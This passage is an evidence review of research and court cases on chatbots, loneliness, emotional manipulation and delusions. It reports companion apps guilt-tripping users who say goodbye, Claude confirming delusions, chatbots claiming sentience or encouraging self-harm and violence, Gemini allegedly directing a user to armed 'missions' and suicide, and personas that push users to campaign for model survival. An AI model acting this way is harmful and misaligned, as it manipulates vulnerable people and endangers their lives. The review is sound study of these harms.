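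This is some evidence that AI use makes people slightly lonelier, but attachment may have little to do with it. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help. People who had used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping, which counts against heavy use as the explanation for the loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and may have expected to feel closer to other people as a result.

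### Confiding in a model or a person

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot that remembers its users creates a stronger bond with them. On five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes each day discussing their relationships with a model. One version of the model had summaries of the earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and the third had neither.

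People felt closer to the model each day, but giving it information about them didn't make them feel any closer or more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the model's access to earlier conversations also had little effect on most measures. The daily growth in closeness is less certain than these comparisons because there was no group without repeated conversations, and about 10% of people dropped out, possibly those who liked the model least.

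Personalisation did affect how comfortable people were asking others for advice. After five days, participants were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts, except that the group whose model used the questionnaire stayed as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model using a set of facts about the user seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, than one that remembers earlier conversations. This is a guess, and the cause of the decline is uncertain because the study had no group without a chatbot.

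*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) directly compared emotional support from a model with support from a person. The researchers asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, mainly because they expected it to be less judgmental. In two of the three experiments, the researchers then ignored this choice and randomly assigned each person to text with an AI or a stranger for five minutes, telling them which it was.

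People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a stranger. Those who had wanted a person but got the AI generally rated it no better than a stranger, although they were more satisfied. Automatic scoring rated the AI's replies equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference seems to come from people's preferences rather than the replies. Earlier studies that found AI support better may therefore have overstated its appeal to people who would rather talk to a human.

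Even an unwanted conversation changed whom people said they would choose to talk to next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70% said they would choose an AI over a stranger, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person.

Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in data from the MIT and OpenAI trial, which had asked people whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could choose an AI, a human, both or neither:

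| Type of daily conversation | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, so this is good evidence that a month of personal conversations with a chatbot makes people more willing to confide in one. However, they may not do so in practice. The same trial found no significant effect of conversation type on how much people socialized with others.

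Flattering chatbots may make other people seem worse by comparison. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used a neutral one. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Yet when participants could choose between flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55% picked the flattering one.

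### Companions that resist a goodbye

In these trials, any attachment was a side effect of a model's style, but some companion apps put emotional pressure on users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in about 11% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some very long ones. A goodbye gives the app a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

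The team then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye. Two people checked the replies for six manipulative tactics, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, produced none.

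To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or a manipulative message taken from the audit, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

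| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Extra messages | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
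| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic made people stay longer, and the most effective one added 82 seconds. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, appears to refer to the number of messages people sent, and the neutral group sent almost none.

The promise of one more thing to say made people curious, while the other tactics made some people angry enough to write back. One participant replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Others were polite to the end, and three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to go. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed longer.

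Users' anger might discourage companies from using the cruder tactics, since people said they would abandon an app that begged them to stay or described grabbing them. But the curiosity hook kept people longest, and it made them no more likely to say they would leave the app or criticise it to others. They did see it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but a company that tracked only usage and complaints would still have good reason to keep it.

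This is the clearest case of emotional manipulation built into a product. The messages appear just after users have said what they want, give them no good reason to change their minds, and serve companies that earn money from time spent in the app. The audit does not show that anyone designed the messages for this purpose. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a possessive character may have been written that way. But Klenk proposes that manipulation can consist of using whatever works without caring whether it gives people good reasons. If so, a company that leaves such replies in place is still responsible for them.

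Another experiment by the same team found that the curiosity hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. Appeals to guilt may need a longer relationship to work, and users' accounts suggest that such appeals can be effective then. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people described feeling responsible for their companion's emotional needs, and one woman said that her companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love.

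### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots can also make people feel better. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people discussed subjects such as gratitude, guilt and depression with a chatbot, while 193 others wrote journal entries on the same subjects. People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling on nine of the 12 subjects, and the difference was larger for unpleasant subjects. The chatbot was consistently more positive than the users, whose own messages gradually became more positive when the subject was painful. However, each conversation lasted about five minutes and each journal entry about one, so some of the benefit may have come from spending more time on the subject.

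Stanford Social Innovation Review reports experiments by De Freitas and others in which AI companions reduced momentary loneliness over a day and a week. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companions reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The paper also reviews a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen fellow participant reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion did, though those pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped.

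The best evidence of a benefit lasting more than a week comes from a trial of Flourish, the app that let people leave. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 486 US students to the app or a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings (by 0.33 standard deviations), and their loneliness had fallen faster. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Students on the waiting list knew they did not have the app, so expectations could explain part of the difference. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app. Another, De Freitas, advises the company and holds shares in it, so Flourish's perfect score in the audit also calls for some caution.

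These benefits are compatible with the less encouraging trials, because a chatbot could comfort someone every evening without making them less lonely the next day. Heffner and colleagues measured happiness right after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues also found a small lift at that point, but the questionnaires at the end of the month showed no sign of it.

A chatbot's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. One that helps more than a journal, or as much as a stranger, may still help less than a friend. Talking to a chatbot may leave someone slightly worse off each time it replaces a call to a sister, but probably not when they are awake at three in the morning with nobody to call. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises research suggesting that companions can help isolated people feel heard, but that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact and deepen loneliness,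 particularly among people who already lack support. The people who benefit most from a single conversation may therefore also be the most at risk from habitual use.

What the chatbot encourages people to do probably matters as well. Flourish recommends activities such as paying someone a compliment, whereas a companion that urges its user to keep chatting competes for time with the rest of that person's life. No trial has directly compared the two kinds of chatbot, and none of those described here lasted longer than six weeks or specifically recruited people who were already isolated. A stronger test would randomly assign lonely people to a companion chatbot, a human peer or neither, and follow them for a year.

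## Records of real conversations

Logs of ordinary use cover people the experiments largely left out, including those who talk to a chatbot for many months and those in acute crisis. But logs have no control group, and most contain little about the person's life outside the chat.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, a chatbot could distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is worthless scrub. It could distort their value judgements by pressing them to put the economy ahead of the wildlife they care about,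 or their actions by drafting a public comment that they submit although it doesn't reflect their view.

To protect privacy, the researchers used automatic classifiers instead of reading the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed those where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe:

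| Distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude leaves a minor error uncorrected | Claude supports a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgements | User sometimes asks Claude's opinion on values | User regularly lets Claude decide what is right | User systematically hands moral judgement to Claude |
| Actions | User asks for input on small decisions | User hands over some significant decisions | User hands over many decisions across different areas of life |

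These ratings measure potential harm. If Claude confirms a delusion, the potential harm counts as severe whether or not the user believes the reply. The team counted harm as realised only if the conversation showed some sign of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. The table applies their rates to that number, using figures for value judgements and actions from Anthropic's summary of the study:

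| Distortion of | Severe potential | Per 100 million | Realised | Per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Value judgements | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) | 48,000 | None detected | – |
| Actions | 0.017% (1 in 6,000) | 17,000 | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Realised distortion of actions can be more common than severe potential for it because the team also looked for realised distortion in conversations with moderate potential. By Anthropic's figures, about one in ten conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs showed signs that the distortion had happened, compared with about one in 50 for actions.

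The daily totals count conversations rather than people, so someone who discusses the same conspiracy every evening is counted each time. They also depend on the assumption that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users. Even on Claude.ai, the rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

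Sharma and colleagues regard their rates of realised distortion as a probable lower bound, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. However, classification errors could make the rates too high. More than 95% of the ratings by Claude, the classifier, fell within one level of a human rating, but a moderate conversation rated as severe would still meet that standard. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If Claude wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe total. The rates are therefore good evidence that such conversations happen, but only a rough guide to how often.

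### Seeking confirmation

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with the user and seldom by inventing facts. In one group of severe cases, users who thought they were under surveillance asked questions such as "am I crazy?", and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most conversations with distorted beliefs escalated, as the theory of sycophantic spirals predicts. Many were about a more ordinary subject, such as what another person thought or felt. For example, Claude treated a glance or the timing of a text message as proof of love.

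Conversations about value judgements were steadier. Users asked whether they were in the wrong. Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the users' accounts, and few users objected.

Anthropic stresses that users in these conversations ask for the verdicts and scripts themselves, so they are not passively manipulated. These cases also differ from the experiments on manipulation because nobody had told Claude to pursue a hidden aim. But a person who asks "am I crazy?" may sincerely want a check on their thinking, and the answer "CONFIRMED" does not provide one.

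The people mentioned earlier who regretted sending messages Claude wrote had sent them to romantic interests, relatives and former partners, often word for word. Some recipients rejected or blocked the sender, and some quarrels got worse. The users then returned to the same conversation upset, and the summary of about 50 such cases includes the remarks "I regretted it instantly" and "you made me do stupid things". These are illustrative quotations from automatic summaries, so they may not be the users' exact words.

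Regret is an imperfect sign that a message went against someone's values, because people also often regret clumsy messages they wrote themselves when the reply is cold. Complaints that the message felt "like playing someone else's game" are better evidence, because they concern the wording and not just the result. The method also misses everyone who felt the same way but never told Claude.

Most people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. In another summary of about 50 cases, users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and prepared public announcements. Some lost money or got into legal trouble, yet most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

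### Approval ratings and the rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false.

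This is a warning for developers who train models on user approval, although it doesn't show that users preferred the distorting replies to better ones. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The team therefore tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite distortion. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share of distorting answers.

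The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were released shortly before then, but the share rose over several months rather than all at once. Conversations about personal subjects also became more common, which explains only part of the rise because the share increased within those subjects too.

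The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion may have risen because different people were giving ratings, or because users had grown more willing to confide in Claude. Better models could also have raised the share by giving people less to complain about. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have potential for distortion, and that 300 of the others are complaints about basic failures. Without those complaints, the same 50 conversations would make up about 7% of the total instead of 5%. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and they had no equivalent data on unrated conversations, which Anthropic keeps for a shorter time.

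### Nineteen people with delusions

The Claude study covers many people but analyzes each conversation separately. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) follows 19 people across 4,761 conversations containing 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person.

The Stanford-led team found these people through a survey for users who believed a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and through the Human Line Project, which runs a support group for such users. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. The team excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had once had to make less flattering. The team could not tell which model nine of the people had used.

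The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might say. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to apply the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators 78% of the time.

In 37.5% of messages, the chatbots said that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance. One told a user that the idea they had just proposed was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". The chatbots implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of messages, spread across 18 of the 19 logs. About half the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half had long discussions of AI sentience. Some devised rituals to preserve "their" chatbot from one session to the next.

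Affection and claims of sentience tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that romantic messages may keep people talking, but people who have fallen in love with a chatbot would probably talk to it longer anyway.

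The chatbots responded inconsistently when users expressed thoughts of suicide, self-harm or violence. Two researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in response to 56% of these messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in response to about 10%. One of the 19 people died by suicide. Another 82 messages expressed violent thoughts about other people, and the chatbot discouraged violence in response to only 17% of them. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, a third and 17%. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

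These logs show that widely used chatbots have said such things to real people, sometimes for months. They can't show how common this is, because the team chose people who had come to harm. They also include no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. The paper describes more than 70% of chatbot messages as sycophantic in one place and more than 80% in another. But it counts summarising what the user has just said as sycophantic, and a chatbot might do that equally often in a harmless conversation.

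The sample probably also leaves out many of the people worst affected. People have to recognise that they were harmed before they join a support group or donate a log, although relatives supplied some of the logs. In the Claude study, most people who had adopted a false belief still held it, and such people would have little reason to answer a survey about harm from chatbots.

### Estimates from the companies

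In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many users showed signs of serious trouble. Platformer applied the percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
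| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the numbers cannot be added together. The share of messages in the last row also includes suicidal thoughts without a plan, and less explicit signs.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates a lot. If its system wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who showed no signs of psychosis or mania, the false alarms would come to 0.1% of users, more than the estimate of 0.07%. Moore and colleagues had a similar problem with a different classifier. They checked 133 messages that it had flagged as violent and found that only 82 were.

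The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. Some people in any large population have psychosis or mania, and some of them use ChatGPT. To find out whether these conditions are more common among its users, researchers would need to use the same method to measure the rate among similar people who don't use it. The figure for emotional attachment is more closely tied to the product, since only users can become attached to ChatGPT, but attachment isn't necessarily harmful.

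For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% sought advice on a personal decision, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those. The rate was 25% for advice on relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the requests for guidance but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back against its answers.

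The 9% can't be compared with the much higher rate that Moore and colleagues found in the logs of people with delusions. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude flattered users or failed to stand its ground, while Moore and colleagues counted individual messages and used a broader definition. Anthropic also reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in a difficult test on relationships. It cannot say how much its new training data contributed.

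### What caused the belief

A log can show a delusion growing over hundreds of messages, but not why it grew. The chatbot may have caused it, or the person may already have been falling ill and talked to the chatbot more as they got worse. The order of messages helps a little because it shows who mentioned an idea first, but someone may suspect their neighbours for weeks before typing anything about it.

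*DelusionEval* (2026) takes 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and has newer models write the next reply. Since the user's side stays the same, any systematic difference between the replies must come from the model. Current chatbots still showed many of the behaviours seen in the original spirals. The test cannot show how the user would have responded, so it's unclear whether a more sceptical reply would have ended the spiral or just led the person to switch to another chatbot.

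Medical records can rule out some other causes. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who became severely manic during eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He believed he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs, and he contacted several politicians. He had no history of drug use and no personal or family history of mental illness, and his physical examination was normal. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was well and working full time. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The support is reasonable, but a first episode of mania can also begin without a chatbot, and mania itself can make people do things more intensely.

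Larger collections of patients have similar limits. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre were patients having their first episode of psychosis. Newly ill people may be especially vulnerable, but we can't tell from this figure without knowing what share of the centre's other patients with psychosis were also having a first episode.

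Companies could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a model and comparing how often users in each group later showed signs of delusion. They would still see only what people typed.

### After the chat, and on other services

Logs rarely show what people did next. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom they would otherwise have asked. In its sample of personal guidance conversations, 22% of people mentioned seeking help elsewhere, such as from family or a professional, but others may have done so without mentioning it. People may also write "I'll send this" and then change their minds, or resign from a job without saying so. Follow-up interviews would help, as they did in the trial of personal advice, but they would still rely on self-reports.

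Outside researchers have had little chance to check the companies' figures. In 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of Claude conversations. Each team studied roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that people usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word, which suggests that those who send its messages unchanged are not typical. But the researchers saw only categories and percentages, which Claude had produced by answering their questions about each conversation. Anthropic says that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

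A company may also miss a problem it isn't looking for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI did not at first see how widespread disturbing conversations were. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

All the prevalence estimates here come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they may not hold for other services. Companion apps, for example, attract people who want a relationship, and in researchers' tests some of these apps answered more than half of goodbyes with a manipulative message. When a company publishes nothing, outsiders depend largely on such tests and on logs that users donate. If people run a model on their own computers, there may be no company that has logs to publish.

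## Cases of people acting for a chatbot

Court files and news reports sometimes include what a person did after talking to a chatbot, which chat logs leave out. One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen, but not to show how often it does. The companies' rough estimates are still the main guide to frequency. The quality of the evidence also varies. A lawsuit contains one side's allegations, a court makes findings only after weighing evidence, and much of the writing about chatbots and their followers is inference from internet posts.

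### The Gavalas lawsuit

In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew his son into a delusion, sent him on armed "missions" and then encouraged his suicide. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that this is the first case of its kind against Gemini.

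Jonathan Gavalas ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business and, according to the family's lawyer, had no history of mental illness. But the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* reports that he was going through a divorce, faced a criminal charge and had stopped paying his mortgage. *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) recounts that he began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel planning. On August 12, he tried Gemini Live, which holds spoken conversations and responds to emotion in the user's voice, and told the chatbot it was "way too real". Within three days, Google had given Gemini a memory of past conversations, and Gavalas had upgraded to a version that cost $250 a month.

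The complaint alleges that by September Gemini was calling him its husband and he had come to believe it was a conscious being in captivity. On September 29, he drove to a storage facility near Miami International Airport with knives and tactical gear. Gemini had allegedly told him that a truck would bring a humanoid robot there, which could serve as Gemini's body, and that he should stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no witnesses. No truck came, and on October 1 he went back for a medical mannequin, but the door code Gemini had given him did not work.

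Neither failure ended Gavalas's belief, because Gemini allegedly explained each one as part of the story. Beck reports in *The Rabbit Hole* that when Gavalas said there was no truck, Gemini called off the mission and told him that the Department of Homeland Security had detected him. It had also allegedly told him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. That would have discouraged him from checking the story with his father, whom he worked beside every day. Brooks, by contrast, gave up his false belief after consulting a competing chatbot.

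Gavalas died by suicide on October 2. The Wall Street Journal reviewed chat transcripts in which Gemini presented his death as the way for the two of them to be together, while he repeatedly expressed fear and worried about his family (Jargon, 2026, *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*). Gemini also directed him to a suicide hotline during their final conversation.

Google offers its sympathies in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* and concedes that its models "are not perfect". The company says that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that it told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

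Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. In its reply brief of July 2026, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), Google argues that people cannot sue over a "hazard" that consists of words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model, or over editorial judgements about when Gemini should refuse to respond. Google also invokes the First Amendment, which protects free speech. These arguments do not depend on whose account of the conversations is right. The brief is the latest reported step in the case, and the judge had not ruled on the motion when Beck wrote about it.

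A ruling for the family would only let the case continue, because a judge deciding such a motion assumes the complaint's factual claims are true. In May 2025, a Florida judge let most of a similar suit over a teenager's death proceed against Google and the maker of the Character.AI app, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The two companies settled several such lawsuits in January 2026 without admitting liability, so no court decided what the chatbot had done in those suits.

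### Conflicting accounts of the conversations

The complaint does not include full transcripts, although Joel Gavalas found about 2,000 printed pages' worth on his son's computer. Journalists have seen some of the material. NDTV, summarising a Wall Street Journal analysis of more than 4,700 messages, reports several details that complicate the family's account. Bloomberg's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that Gavalas had "never requested or initiated" the persona. The main differences are:

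| | Complaint | Chat logs, as journalists describe them | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Gemini adopted it unasked | Gavalas named the chatbot Xia, and it returned his romantic feelings | – |
| Role play | Gavalas asked whether it was role play, and Gemini said no | Gemini called it role play several times, then the story resumed | It was fantasy role play |
| Real places | Gemini sent him to them | Gemini suggested them at his request | – |
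| Crisis help | No safeguards worked and no human intervened | Gemini suggested hotlines and sometimes tried to end the conversation | Gemini referred him to a hotline many times |

Several of these accounts could be true. In 2,000 pages, Gemini could have denied that the story was role play on one day and confirmed it on another. The complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content. This is compatible with the claim that nobody intervened, because an automatic flag doesn't necessarily lead to any action.

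Google's reply about role play is relevant but incomplete. Someone who writes a spy story with a chatbot knows that the spies aren't real, so the chatbot can reasonably stay in character. Gavalas took knives and drove about 90 minutes to a real building, and according to the Miami Herald he had also sent Gemini photos of knives. By then, the conversation itself contained evidence that he was not treating it as a story. However, according to Google's motion, when Gemini tried at one point to end the conversation for his safety, Gavalas replied that it had misinterpreted him, so a person can persuade a model to disregard a correct warning sign.

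The reminders that Gemini was an AI may also have done little for him, because he already knew it was software and believed it was conscious. He needed to be told repeatedly that the robot, the truck and the federal agents did not exist. NDTV reports that the reminders distressed him and that he quickly steered the conversation back to the story.

If the quoted transcripts are accurate, the case shows that a widely used chatbot can give a user a plan that the user then tries to carry out. Gavalas might not have been well even without Gemini, since suicide rarely has a single cause and he had serious troubles before he first used it.

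### The Windsor Castle intruder

In an earlier case, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, planned an attack and confided in a chatbot. On Christmas Day 2021, he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to offences including one under the Treason Act. In October 2023, a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

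Earlier that December, Chail had signed up to the companion app Replika and created a partner called Sarai. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he explained his purpose, it called the idea wise. He believed they would be united after his death, much as Gavalas came to believe he could join Gemini.

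But Chail already had the plan when he began talking to the chatbot. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians, and he had applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police to get near the royal family. The judge, Nicholas Hilliard, found that Chail had homicidal thoughts and acted on them before he became psychotic. Hilliard also considered him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement because he was lonely and depressed.

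The court did not have to decide whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without that encouragement. A friend who heard the same confession would probably have been alarmed, and might have told somebody. Sarai approved, which could have strengthened his resolve if it was weakening, or could have made no difference because he already had a motive and a target. The messages prove that a chatbot of 2021 would endorse an assassination when a user proposed one, but they don't prove that it persuaded Chail to attempt one.

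### Spiral personas

Chail and Gavalas each acted alone, but Adele Lopez described a pattern involving many people in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong. Lopez had looked through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit, and found users who appeared to be working on behalf of characters their chatbots had adopted.

In Lopez's account, these cases usually start with long, open-ended conversations about subjects such as consciousness or spirituality, most often with GPT-4o. The model begins to write as a being that has woken up. It often takes a name and keeps returning to spirals and recursion, which is why Lopez calls these characters spiral personas. The user comes to see the two of them as partners, or a "dyad". Lopez dates the start of most cases to around April 2025, roughly when ChatGPT gained a fuller memory of past conversations.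 That memory allowed a persona to carry over between conversations without the user having to rebuild it.

The user then begins to post for the persona, often using text the chatbot has written. A chatbot cannot open a Reddit account in an ordinary conversation, so the user acts as its intermediary. Some posts contain "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Others contain "spores", which preserve a persona so that a user can recreate it after the company changes or removes the model. Users also publish manifestos, set up forums and campaign for AI rights.

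Lopez calls the pattern parasitic because the personas spread by using people's time and effort, often to their detriment. This could happen without a persona wanting anything. A chain letter with instructions to copy it will outlast one without them. Similarly, if some personas happen to lead their users to post seeds, those personas will become more common. A persona that leads its user to campaign for the model's survival might also last longer.

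Lopez's evidence is strongest on the similarity of the posts. Strangers produced the same symbols, vocabulary and kinds of project, which is hard to explain if each was just expressing private beliefs. Some of this could have come from users reading one another's posts. But a model can also produce such themes without a human in the conversation. When Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other in 2025, the conversations usually moved towards consciousness and spirituality, and sometimes ended in long strings of spiral symbols. Claude is a different company's model, so this shows only that training can give a model such a tendency.

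Many of the users may have been role-playing. People have written in character on the internet for decades, and someone who posts a persona's manifesto may not believe it. Posts alone rarely show whether the user does. Spending money, leaving a job or hiding plans from relatives is better evidence of belief, as when James secretly bought a computer to free ChatGPT.

Others may have held these beliefs already. Lopez found that drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were common among the people affected. Someone who had long believed that spirits speak through objects may have thought one was speaking through the chatbot, and would then have asked it leading questions from the start. Prior beliefs explain who was affected better than they explain why their chatbots used the same words.

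The sample is also highly selective, because Lopez looked for people who posted strange material in public. That excludes people who had the same conversations but dismissed them. Even 1,000 genuine cases would be only about one in 800,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Many others may not have posted, but counting posts cannot show how many.

The most serious problem with calling the personas "parasitic" is that many of the posts appeared in little-read forums, where the other contributors were posting for personas of their own. A parasite that rarely reaches a new host dies out. If 100 posted seeds lead to fewer than 100 new posted seeds, the chain shrinks, and most personas must be coming directly from the model. Researchers could test Lopez's claim by tracing how many users adopted a persona after trying somebody's seed, and how many of those then posted a seed themselves. Without that evidence,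 Lopez makes a good case that GPT-4o could bring out similar behaviour in many people, but a much weaker one that the personas reproduce.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

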